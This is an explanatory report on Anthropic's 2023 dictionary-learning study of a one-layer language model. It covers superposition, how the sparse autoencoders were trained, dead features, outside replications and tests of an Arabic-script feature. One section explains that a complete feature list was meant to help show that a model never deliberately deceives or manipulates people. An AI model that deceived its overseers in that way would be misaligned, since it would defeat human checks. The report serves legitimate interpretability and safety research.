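# Anthropic's 2023 dictionary of features in a one-layer language model

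## The model, its unreadable neurons and the aim of listing every feature

In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), in which they tried to break the internal activity of a very small language model into parts that a person can read. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activity of the model's 512 neurons from a few items on a much longer list. Each item is a feature, and the whole list is a dictionary. The dictionaries range from 512 to 131,072 features, and the researchers mostly examined one with 4,096. They put every feature of 90 dictionaries online, with texts that activate it and its effects on the model's predictions, so anyone can check their reading of it. A language model scored the whole 4,096-feature dictionary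 for readability, while a person scored only a small random sample.

The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs.

### From text to a prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns more probability to the token that actually came next. The loss, the usual measure of the model's error, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, averaged over many tokens.

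Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a row of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the row is 128 numbers long. It starts as a code for the token, and two kinds of block then add to it. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, so the row for "the" can reflect that the passage is about physics. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. In this model it computes 512 weighted sums of the 128 numbers and sets every negative sum to zero, an operation called ReLU. These 512 units are the neurons, and a neuron's value on a given token is its activation. A second set of weights converts the 512 activations back into 128 numbers, which are added to the residual stream. A final matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit,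 for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

The model is hard to analyse because of ReLU, the step that sets negative sums to zero. Anthropic researchers had earlier worked out a one-layer transformer with attention but no MLP layer by rewriting its equations to eliminate the hidden states, which ReLU prevents. Bricken and colleagues call the one-layer transformer with an ordinary MLP layer, in some sense, the simplest language model they "profoundly don't understand". Its states are also too numerous to list. Even if each of its 512 neurons could only be on or off, there would be about 10<sup>154</sup> possible patterns, so an explanation has to consist of parts that can be understood separately.

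### Neurons that respond to several things

The neuron looks like the natural piece. If each one tracked a single thing, 512 labels would describe the layer.

One neuron in the model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask a server for a page) and Korean text. No ordinary concept covers all four. Researchers had already found a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of input are called polysemantic, and those that respond to only one kind are called monosemantic. A polysemantic neuron is a poor unit for explaining a model because its activation alone doesn't show which kind of input is present, and switching it off may disturb how the model handles all of them.

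*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing its activation also alters the model's behaviour with respect to both. Collecting texts that strongly activate the neuron tests only the first condition.

Calling a neuron's inputs "unrelated" is also a human judgement, so it is open to some doubt. The discussion below the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of an instrument that measures entropy. Someone who saw the reading rise when two gases mixed, and again in other situations that looked quite different, might conclude that the instrument was polysemantic, when it was measuring one quantity that they had no concept for. Citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean are hard to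 explain this way, but some milder cases might have such an explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since challenged the general complaint against neurons, reporting in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.

### Superposition

Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity observed in neurons. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. This report calls these hypothetical things "underlying features", meaning units that the model itself uses whether or not any dictionary has found them. "Feature" alone means a unit that an autoencoder has learned, which may or may not match an underlying feature.

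The 512 neuron activations at one token are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and a combination of neurons is a direction that may not line up with any axis. At most 512 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. These directions interfere with one another, because activity along one registers faintly along the others.

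Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks will pay this price under the right conditions. They built networks that squeeze a list of numbers *x* into a shorter list and then try to restore it:

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W x* + *b*)

Here *W* compresses *x*, its transpose *W*ᵀ restores it, and *b* is an adjustable offset. The entries of *x* stand for underlying features, and because the experimenters made them up, they know exactly what the network should recover. When most entries are active most of the time, a network with five hidden dimensions keeps only the five most important. When the entries are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero, the network stores extra ones, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions.

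One pair of features shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a network stores two non-negative feature values, *p* and *q*, only as their difference, *h* = *p* − *q*. It recovers the first as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). If only the first feature is active, this correctly gives *p* and 0. If both are active, they partly cancel and the readings are wrong. If each is active on one token in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active on only one token in ten thousand, so one number can represent two features with few errors. If each were active on half of all tokens, the readings would be wrong on a quarter of them.

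Superposition can support computation as well as storage. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. The straightforward method uses two neurons per input, so it would cover only 20 inputs. When the inputs were sparse, the trained network represented more of them than it had neurons. Each neuron took part in several computations, so anyone examining a single neuron would find it polysemantic.

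If something similar happens in a language model, the readable units are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, so choosing 512 better axes would not be enough. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained dictionaries up to 256 times the size of the layer. But a larger dictionary creates another problem, because 512 known numbers cannot in general determine 4,096 unknown ones. This can be solved only by assuming that nearly all the unknowns are zero, a case mathematicians study as compressed sensing. How wide the layer must be depends on the method used to recover the unknowns. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of nonzero entries, whereas a search for the sparsest solution can succeed with a width proportional to that number.

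Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues had first hoped to build models without superposition, so they trained some in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Superposition is impossible in such models because it requires combinations of active neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain with a small calculation why a neuron would respond to more than one situation. They consider one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it comes on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69. But the activation is then identical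 for A and B, so no dictionary computed from it can tell them apart.

This led the researchers to rule out designing cleaner models, which left them with decomposing an ordinary model after training. It also makes mixed neurons weaker evidence of superposition, though Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses in 2026.

### Why the list would have to be complete

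A single readable feature is useful even without a full inventory of features. A researcher can watch for when it activates, measure what it adds to a prediction, or change its value and see whether the output changes as expected.

One example is enough to show that a model contains a certain kind of feature, but showing that it contains none requires checking every feature. Elhage and colleagues discussed this need in 2022, in the part of their paper on the strategic picture of superposition. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and they saw the ability to "enumerate over all features" as a promising tool. A full list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for. They treated superposition as a safety problem as well as a scientific curiosity because, without it, a network's neurons would already provide that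 list.

The researchers cautioned that a model that represents the world will have to represent deceit, if only to follow a novel, so the absence of a "deceptive behavior" feature isn't quite the thing to hope for. A more useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in certain of the model's internal computations. Supporting that claim requires a complete list of features and an account of how they interact.

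Chris Olah, also an author of the dictionary study, returned to the idea in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), a little over four months before that study. He described a complete set of features as a way to get at all of a model's behaviour, and called the idea vague and highly speculative. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call it "enumerative safety" and credit *Toy Models of Superposition*. Even a complete list would not be sufficient unless every description held for all inputs, including rare ones that no researcher has tried. Otherwise, a harmless label could hide a dangerous case. Some of the field has since adopted less ambitious goals. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why his team moved to what he calls a more pragmatic vision.

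In their 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues set a lower standard for a dictionary than enumerative safety would require. They count a decomposition as useful if people can describe when each feature is active, the feature's effects on later computation fit that description, and the features together account for a significant portion of what the MLP layer does. They take no position on whether a model is fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

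### Two small models

The model, called model A, has one attention block and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Anthropic's researchers trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They chose the Pile over the company's internal data so that others could repeat the work. They also trained model B with the same settings and data but a different random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. A feature that appears in both models is less likely to be an accident of one training run. A/1 is a dictionary for model A, and A/1/2357 is feature 2357 in that dictionary. The dictionaries increase in size from A/0 to A/5, with 512 features in A/0 and 4,096 in A/1.

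Bricken and colleagues give three reasons for working with a single layer. A small model probably has fewer underlying features than a large one, so a dictionary of practical size might cover all of them. Such dictionaries also take little compute to train, which lets the researchers try many settings. Finally, training a small model for far longer than usual takes relatively little compute, and they hypothesized that longer training would give it cleaner internal representations.

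The researchers' remaining reason for using a one-layer model is that it makes a feature's effect on the output easy to work out. Only fixed matrices and a rescaling step, layer normalisation, come after the MLP layer. Apart from the rescaling, doubling a feature's activation doubles its effect on every logit. Each feature has a fixed set of logit weights, one per vocabulary token, so a researcher can see which next tokens it makes more likely without running the model. In a deeper model, the later layers would transform the feature's contribution in ways that depend on what else is active.

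The authors acknowledge that this convenience weakens the study as evidence about other models. If the output depends almost linearly on the MLP layer's activations, it is not very surprising that those activations decompose into directions, and the result is less likely to carry over to models with many layers. They were somewhat reassured that other researchers had found readable directions in deeper transformers.

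### Earlier and parallel work

Dictionary learning is much older than language models, and researchers had applied it to word embeddings and to one 12-layer transformer before 2022. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge introduced the use of sparse autoencoders to address superposition in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, and were slightly surprised that a plain autoencoder with a penalty on activity recovered those directions. It still did so when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary.

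The results on a real language model, a small transformer, were inconclusive. The model had six layers according to the report, though Bricken and colleagues describe it as having one. The signs that had marked success on artificial data looked different on real activations, and the team could not tell whether it had found the right directions. A later retrospective on the report calls the language-model results underwhelming and gives too little training as the suspected cause. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's group with concentrating on the sparse autoencoder when they themselves were exploring it as one of several approaches.

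Sharkey also supervised the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which appeared in September 2023, the month before Anthropic's. They studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two public models with several layers, so their results are part of the evidence that the method works in models with more than one layer. Their features scored higher on an automatic measure of readability than those from rival methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. They thought this decline might partly reflect the limits of automatic scoring.

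Cunningham and colleagues also mostly decomposed a different part of the model, the residual stream. One could rotate all its coordinates and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to be readable. In an MLP layer, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives more reason to expect single neurons to be readable and makes "more readable than a neuron" a harder test for features to pass. When Cunningham and colleagues tried MLP layers, many of their features never became active. Outside the early layers, a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons might have fewer than half of its features active enough to score, leaving fewer working features than neurons. They had trained on between 5 and 50 million activation vectors, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for the MLP layer of model A.

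## How the dictionaries were trained

### Why the researchers gave up on clean neurons

Bricken and colleagues turned to dictionaries after failing to train a language model with readable neurons. In 2022, their group had tried a new activation function, SoLU, in which a strongly active neuron suppresses the others in its layer. Barez and colleagues recount that more neurons became monosemantic, but the suppressed ones stayed polysemantic, and the layer normalisation that followed could amplify their weak activity enough to matter again. The 2023 team also trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, but this failed too.

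The one-neuron calculation given earlier shows why: among four equally common situations, a neuron that comes on for both A and B gives a lower loss (0.69) than a neuron that comes on for A alone (0.82). Both figures follow from one rule. With no neuron at all, the loss would be ln 4, about 1.39. A neuron that is on for a fraction *p* of tokens lowers it by

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

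This is 0.56 when *p* is ¼ and peaks at 0.69 when *p* is ½, so a lone neuron does best when it is on about half the time. If every situation is rare, it can be on that often only by responding to many of them. The result depends on how common the situations are. If A made up 40% of tokens and the others 20% each, the two arrangements would do equally well, and if A were any more common, a neuron for A alone would do better. But most things a language model has to recognise are far rarer than that.

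Mixing features in one neuron can lower the loss that language models minimise. If training instead minimised the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, both arrangements in the example would have a loss of exactly ½, and mixing would bring no advantage. Bricken and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder, which minimises a squared error, can therefore learn unmixed features even though the language model's loss does not favour unmixed neurons.

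The team concluded in 2023 that changing the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model. Their experiments had restricted which neurons could be active, and other researchers have since restricted the connections between neurons. Barez and colleagues describe transformers trained with nearly all their weights at zero, in some cases more than 99%. These models have more monosemantic neurons and much smaller circuits, but they perform worse for their size, need far more compute to train, and are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team's conclusion still looks right for the approach they tried, but it was too early to extend it to every architecture.

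### Why they chose a weak method

Dictionary learning looks for a set of directions such that every activation vector is roughly a sum of a few of them. Even when the directions are known, finding the right few for a given vector is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Classic methods approximate the answer by repeated search. Matching pursuit, for example, picks the direction that best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. K-SVD alternates between running a search like this and improving the directions.

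Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods before they settled on the sparse autoencoder, which computes all the feature activations in a single pass. One reason was that an autoencoder can train on billions of examples. They also worried that the classic methods might be "too strong" and could extract information from the 512 neurons that the language model itself cannot. The resulting features would describe the activations correctly but play no part in the model's computation. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at recovering features from superposition, and not much better.

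*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an autoencoder with an encoder as simple as Anthropic's must miss part of the solution, even where compressed sensing guarantees that a full solution exists. In practice the loss may be small. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, scaled K-SVD, an older dictionary learning method, up to millions of samples and tested it on two language models with six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for such dictionaries. It was competitive with sparse autoencoders but did not clearly beat them, which suggests that the autoencoders were already finding good solutions. The worry that a stronger method might find features the model cannot use is harder to assess. It rests on an analogy between the autoencoder and the MLP layer, and similar benchmark scores don't show whether either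 method finds such features.

### From activations to features and back

The autoencoder takes the 512 activations at one token, *x*, and tries to reproduce them through a wider layer of features:

*x̄* = *x* − *b*<sub>d</sub>

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub> *x̄* + *b*<sub>e</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>d</sub> *f* + *b*<sub>d</sub>

The autoencoder first subtracts a learned bias, *b*<sub>d</sub>, from each activation vector. This bias starts at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. The encoder, *W*<sub>e</sub>, then computes one weighted sum per feature and adds that feature's own bias, and ReLU turns the sums into *f*, the list of feature activations. The decoder, *W*<sub>d</sub>, holds one direction over the neurons for each feature, and the set of these directions is the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its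 feature's activation, sums the results, and adds *b*<sub>d</sub> back.

Training minimises the average over many tokens of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the 512 neurons. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by a constant, λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Every decoder direction must have length 1. Otherwise, training could lengthen the directions and shrink the activations in proportion, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

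A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. The layer has two neurons, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The shared bias is (1, 1) and λ is 0.1. Suppose the activations at some token are (2.6, 2.2). Subtracting the bias leaves (1.6, 1.2). The encoder's weights for the three features are (1, −1.5), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and its biases are 0, 0 and −0.85, so the sums are −0.2, −0.4 and 1.95. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so only the third feature is active. The decoder multiplies (0.8, 0.6) by 1.95 and adds the bias back, which gives (2.56, 2.17). The squared error, summed over the two neurons, is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.195, so the total loss is 0.1975.

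The first two features could have reproduced the input perfectly with activations of 1.6 and 1.2, but the L1 penalty would then have been 0.28. The penalty therefore favours one well-fitting feature over two general ones. It also makes activations slightly too small, a bias that researchers call shrinkage. An activation of exactly 2 on the third feature would have left no error, but the total loss would have been 0.2, slightly more than the minimum of 0.1975.

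This objective does not include the language model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues treat that as an advantage, because a feature's effect on the next token can then serve as an independent check on its interpretation. But the objective also penalizes reconstruction errors equally, whether or not they affect the model's output. Model A's 512 activations pass through a matrix that reduces them to 128 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output.

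### Eight billion activations

To collect training data, the researchers ran the language model on 40 million passages from the Pile and kept the activations of 250 tokens from each, 10 billion vectors in all. They shuffled these so that each batch mixed tokens from many passages. They then trained the autoencoder for a million steps on batches of 8,192 vectors, using a little over 8 billion of the vectors and none more than once. Repeating data, or taking too many tokens from one passage, led to more features that stopped activating.

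The researchers wanted so much data partly because rare features have few chances to appear. They also found that features became subjectively "sharper" with more training data. Valentin and colleagues cite a theoretical bound, derived for idealised data, under which the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the square of the number of directions in the dictionary. Lower learning rates also helped if training lasted long enough.

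### Restarting dead features

During training, some features stop activating on any token. Such a feature is dead, and ordinary training can't revive it, because its encoder weights change only on tokens where it is active. The researchers dealt with this by resampling, in which a dead feature gets a new direction taken from an input that the dictionary handles badly. Their procedure has six steps:

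1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every feature that has not activated in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million tokens.
2. Measure the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. Give each input a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss, so that an input with three times the loss is nine times as likely to be chosen.
4. For each dead feature, draw one input, scale it to length 1, and make it the feature's new decoder direction.
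5. Point the feature's encoder weights in the same direction, with a fifth of the average length among live features, and set its encoder bias to zero.
6. Clear the optimiser's running averages for every number that has changed.

A restarted feature gets small encoder weights so that it responds only weakly at first and disturbs the other features as little as possible. This method worked better than not resampling or restarting from random weights, but it still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. The last restart comes a tenth of the way through training, so a feature that dies after that stays dead.

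Resampling revives dead features but doesn't explain why they are dead. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found one cause that is present before training begins. If the activations have a large average compared with their variation from token to token, a new feature that points away from the average receives a negative sum on every input, so it never activates. They call the ratio of average to variation γ, and derive the expected share of features that start out dead in this way as Φ(−*C*/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *C* is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. Almost no features are dead at γ = 1, about a fifth are at γ = 5, and the share approaches one half as γ grows. Identical autoencoders had almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts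 the structure of proteins.

Subtracting the average removed this kind of death in every model that Simon and colleagues tested. This result gives a firmer reason for the bias subtraction in the 2023 autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues had adopted the subtraction because autoencoders without it failed on artificial data. They say that they did not test each of their modifications in isolation and that they support some with intuition and anecdote.

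### Separate weights for encoder and decoder

Many autoencoders tie their weights, so the encoder reuses the decoder's directions. Cunningham and colleagues did this in 2023. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ, because when directions overlap, the best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the one that represents it. In the miniature case above, tied weights with no encoder biases would activate all three features, at 1.6, 1.2 and 2, and put the reconstruction twice as far from the bias as it should be. The separate encoder avoids this by giving the first two features negative weights that cancel their response to an input belonging to the third.

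The researchers saw the same pattern in their trained dictionaries. Three features in A/1 respond to different parts of base64 text, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. Their decoder directions are similar, but their encoder weights differ more, which helps keep each feature from activating on the others' inputs.

Dictionaries may train better when the encoder and decoder are not completely independent. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) multiplied each feature's encoder weights by the matching entries of its decoder direction and summed the products. The sums clustered near 1 and near 0. Features with sums near 1 tended to score better on measures of quality, although the correlation with automatic readability scores was only 0.32. Forcing the sum to equal 1 for every feature, which still lets the encoder and decoder point in different directions, reduced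 dead features from about 20% to almost none in dictionaries of about 4,000 features.

### Many runs and no trusted score

The researchers increased the number of features from run A/0 to run A/5 while keeping λ fixed. In other runs, they also varied λ. When they compared a dictionary for model A with one for model B, the two had identical settings but were trained on the activations of different tokens. Larger dictionaries tend to replace broad features with narrower ones rather than just adding features to the same list.

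Choosing between runs was difficult because low loss does not guarantee readable features. Bricken and colleagues hoped to find a single measure based on information theory, expecting the best dictionary to give the shortest total description of the autoencoder and the data. This did not work, because some runs with hundreds of features active on each token reconstructed the activations more accurately and so scored better than much sparser runs.

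The researchers combined several signals to judge the dictionaries. They inspected features manually, measured reconstruction error, and tested the method on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They also plotted histograms of feature density, the fraction of tokens on which a feature is active, on a logarithmic scale. The histograms often had two peaks. In the run A/16, one peak was at a density of about one token in 100,000 and the other at about one in ten million. Almost all the features around the higher-density peak seemed interpretable, and almost none around the lower-density peak did. The researchers named the lower group the ultralow density cluster and suspected that it was an artefact of autoencoder training.

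In runs with many features and a strong penalty, the two groups overlapped. To separate them, the researchers also needed the encoder bias and the product of encoder and decoder that Brzozowski and Chung later studied. They call density a decent proxy for quality, but they base this on their own impression of which features made sense.

The researchers checked the 4,096 features of A/1 on 100 million tokens. Of these features, 168 were never active, and another 292 belonged to the ultralow density cluster, each active on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers left both groups out of their later analyses, which leaves 3,636 features, or 89% of the dictionary. The exclusion is reasonable, since a feature that is almost never active contributes almost nothing. But nearly all of the excluded features are unreadable, so the study's readability results apply only to the remaining features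 and would be somewhat lower for the full dictionary.

### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic had invited to comment on the work, ran the first outside test. For *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), he trained autoencoders on a different one-layer model, which had 2,048 neurons and a smoother activation function than ReLU and had been trained on web text and Python code. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, eight per neuron as in A/1, and trained on 2 billion tokens in about twelve hours on a single graphics processor. His first few attempts failed because λ was too high, and nearly every feature died.

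Nanda reproduced the main result. Six of the first eight features outside the rare group were interpretable. One was active on headlines and other title-case text, and another was active on phrases such as "and I" and made "'ll" more likely to come next. Nanda checked the features alone, quickly and without scoring rules, so the check supports the claim that interpretable features are common but gives no reliable rate.

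About 60% of his features formed an ultra-rare cluster, against 7% in A/1. He suggested that his simpler way of restarting features, with fresh random weights, might be responsible. The two figures also use different thresholds. He counted features as ultra-rare if they were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, while Bricken and colleagues used one in a million for A/1. Many ordinary features in A/1 would fall below his threshold. However, his histogram had two clear peaks, so the cluster was not just a result of the threshold he chose.

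The rare features had almost identical encoder weights. Nanda compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and 97.5% of the rare features scored above 0.95 against the group's average. On one input, 95% of them were active at once. Their decoder directions, however, had almost nothing in common. A second autoencoder trained with a different random seed produced the same shared encoder direction, which suggested that the direction reflected something in the language model. When he trained another autoencoder that was prevented from using that direction, a new cluster of rare features formed along a different one. He could not work out what the shared direction meant, and removing the whole cluster hardly affected the reconstruction.

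Among the ordinary features, the median cosine similarity between the encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5. Nanda took this as evidence for keeping the two separate. It shows that training moves them apart when they are not forced to match, but it doesn't show that this makes the features better.

Nanda also measured how many neurons each feature involves. For each decoder direction, he squared the weights and calculated what share of the total came from the largest few. About 4% of the ordinary features depended mainly on one neuron, another 4% on two to ten, and 92% were spread more widely, with the top ten neurons supplying less than 35% of the total. The weights were still far more uneven than those of random directions, so individual neurons retained some special role. Nanda could not rule out that the autoencoder adds noise to directions that are really concentrated in fewer neurons.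 His code also mistakenly failed to keep the decoder directions at length 1, which may have affected his other results.

### What the rare cluster was

One reader of Nanda's post proposed that the rare features were still dying. A feature's weights change only when it is active, so it dies more slowly as it activates less often. This explanation fitted a remark by Bricken and colleagues that more of the cluster died with longer training, but it fitted less well with the late part of Nanda's run, where rare features began to activate more often.

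In February 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* explained the shared direction more fully. Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan had traced it to a few of the language model's neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Nearly all features put similar weight on these neurons. Ordinary features also put high weight on other neurons, while rare features put almost no weight on any others.

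In the researchers' account, a feature that never learns a useful decoder direction adds to the penalty whenever it activates, without improving the reconstruction. Training therefore pushes its activation down and shrinks its weights on most neurons towards zero. The weakly active neurons are an exception because subtracting the bias leaves each of them with a nearly constant nonzero value. In an invented example, a value of −0.1 and an encoder weight of 5 would lower the feature's sum by 0.5 on every token, just as a more negative encoder bias would. Training therefore increases such weights in every failing feature, so these features all end up pointing in the same direction. This would also explain why the direction stayed the same when the seed changed, since it depends on the language model's neurons and not on the autoencoder's starting weights.

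Anthropic presented this explanation as preliminary work and confirmed some of its implications on larger models. If it is right, the cluster consists of features that the L1 penalty suppressed before they came to represent anything, so it contains no hidden concept that researchers failed to decode. The same note reports that most features in very wide dictionaries ended up in the cluster, so a 2023 dictionary with 131,072 entries may have far fewer working features.

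### How practice has changed

Anthropic had replaced much of this recipe by April 2024, according to its *Circuits Updates* (2024). Decoder directions could now have any length, and the penalty multiplied each activation by the length of its direction. Like the old rule, this prevented training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening directions to compensate. The penalty also started at zero and rose over the first 5% of training, and the encoder no longer subtracted the decoder's bias. With these changes, fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, so resampling was no longer needed, and dictionaries could grow to several million features.

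Shrinkage proved harder to fix. In early 2024 Anthropic tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for strongly active features and so does not push their activations down. The dictionaries improved on the usual measures, often by a wide margin, giving more accurate predictions for the same number of active features. But the features were much harder to interpret, and some were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, so the team set the idea aside. In January 2025, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* described a recipe that again used a tanh penalty, now combined with JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold and leaves activations above it at full size. The recipe also applies a slight pressure to inactive features so that they can become active again.

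Barez and colleagues report that by late 2026, researchers used the plain L1 autoencoder mainly as a baseline. Common replacements include JumpReLU and TopK. TopK drops the L1 penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the most active features on each token. These designs reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity, but this does not reliably make their features more useful for other tasks.

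## Four features tested in detail, and their counterparts in a second model

Training a dictionary yields thousands of directions without labels, and some of them may mean nothing. Bricken and colleagues first made their case on four features of A/1 that they could test thoroughly. One is active on Arabic script, one on DNA sequences, one on Hebrew and one on base64. For each of them, the researchers tried to establish five claims:

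1. When the feature is active, its context is usually present (specificity).
2. When the context is present, the feature is usually active (sensitivity).
3. The feature changes the model's predictions in a way that fits the context.
4. The feature does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. Dictionary learning finds a similar feature in a different model.

"Towards Monosemanticity" tests specificity most carefully, because a feature that is active almost only on Arabic text isn't polysemantic in the usual sense, even if it misses some Arabic text.

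### A computed stand-in for each context

Testing specificity and sensitivity on 40 million tokens requires a way to recognise Arabic or DNA without a person reading the text. The researchers wrote a formula for each context, which they call a proxy, to serve as a stand-in for human judgement:

log [ *P*(*s* | context) / *P*(*s*) ]

Here *s* is a string ending at the token in question. The numerator is the string's probability in the context, and the denominator is its probability in the training data as a whole, which the researchers estimated by multiplying the overall frequencies of its tokens. A positive score means the string is more likely in the context than overall. Since a feature may respond partly to earlier text, they scored strings of different lengths ending at the same token and kept the highest score. Features add to the logits, which are on a logarithmic scale, so the researchers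 expected activations to follow log-likelihoods and took the logarithm of the ratio.

For DNA and base64, the researchers treated the context as random characters. In DNA, each of the letters A, T, C and G has a probability of 1/4. In base64, each of the 64 permitted characters has a probability of 1/64, and any other character has 10<sup>−10</sup>. For example, twelve DNA letters have a probability of (1/4)<sup>12</sup>, about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. If the tokenizer splits them into four tokens, each of which makes up one in 100,000 tokens of the training data (an invented frequency), then *P*(*s*) is 10<sup>−20</sup> and the score is about 29. Common words consist of permitted base64 characters but don't score highly, because random base64 would produce "the" only once in 262,144 tries, far less often than ordinary text does.

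Arabic and Hebrew are easier to recognise because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps each script in its own blocks. By Bayes' rule, the ratio for Arabic equals *P*(Arabic | *s*) / *P*(Arabic). The researchers set the numerator to 1 if every character in the string is Arabic and to 10<sup>−10</sup> if any is not. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. An all-Arabic string therefore scores about ln(1/0.0013), or 6.6, and a string with one Latin letter scores about −16, so the score is close to a yes-or-no label. For tokens that hold only part of a character, the researchers sampled real occurrences and counted how often they came from Arabic text.

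### The Arabic feature: when it is active

Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active, against 0.13% of all tokens. The share rises from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at activations above 5. Even 25% is nearly 200 times the base rate. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the stand-in counts punctuation inside an Arabic sentence as non-Arabic.

Bricken and colleagues did not determine what the weak activations on other text represent. They argue that the weak activations matter less, because a feature's effect on the logits grows with its activation. When they weighted every activation by its size, most of the total came from Arabic text.

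A/1/3450 is less sensitive than it is specific. In a random sample of text, it did not activate on five instances of "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another feature specific to Arabic script, A/1/3134, was active in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and A/1/3450 is usually active only on the second, while A/1/3399 is active on the first. Several features therefore cover Arabic, and the claim of sensitivity fits the group better than it fits A/1/3450 alone.

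The researchers summarised both properties with a Pearson correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the stand-in. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in exact proportion. The correlation drops if the feature is active outside Arabic text or inactive within it.

### The Arabic feature: what it does to predictions

Because the autoencoder's training ignored the model's predictions, the researchers checked the feature's effect on them separately, in three ways. They began with its logit weights:

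*v*<sub>i</sub> = *d*<sub>i</sub> *W*<sub>down</sub> π *L* *W*<sub>unembed</sub>

The feature's direction over the 512 neurons is *d*<sub>i</sub>, and *W*<sub>down</sub> converts it into the 128 numbers of the residual stream. To approximate layer normalisation, π then subtracts the mean and *L* rescales each entry. Finally, *W*<sub>unembed</sub> gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers shifted each feature's weights to have a median of zero.

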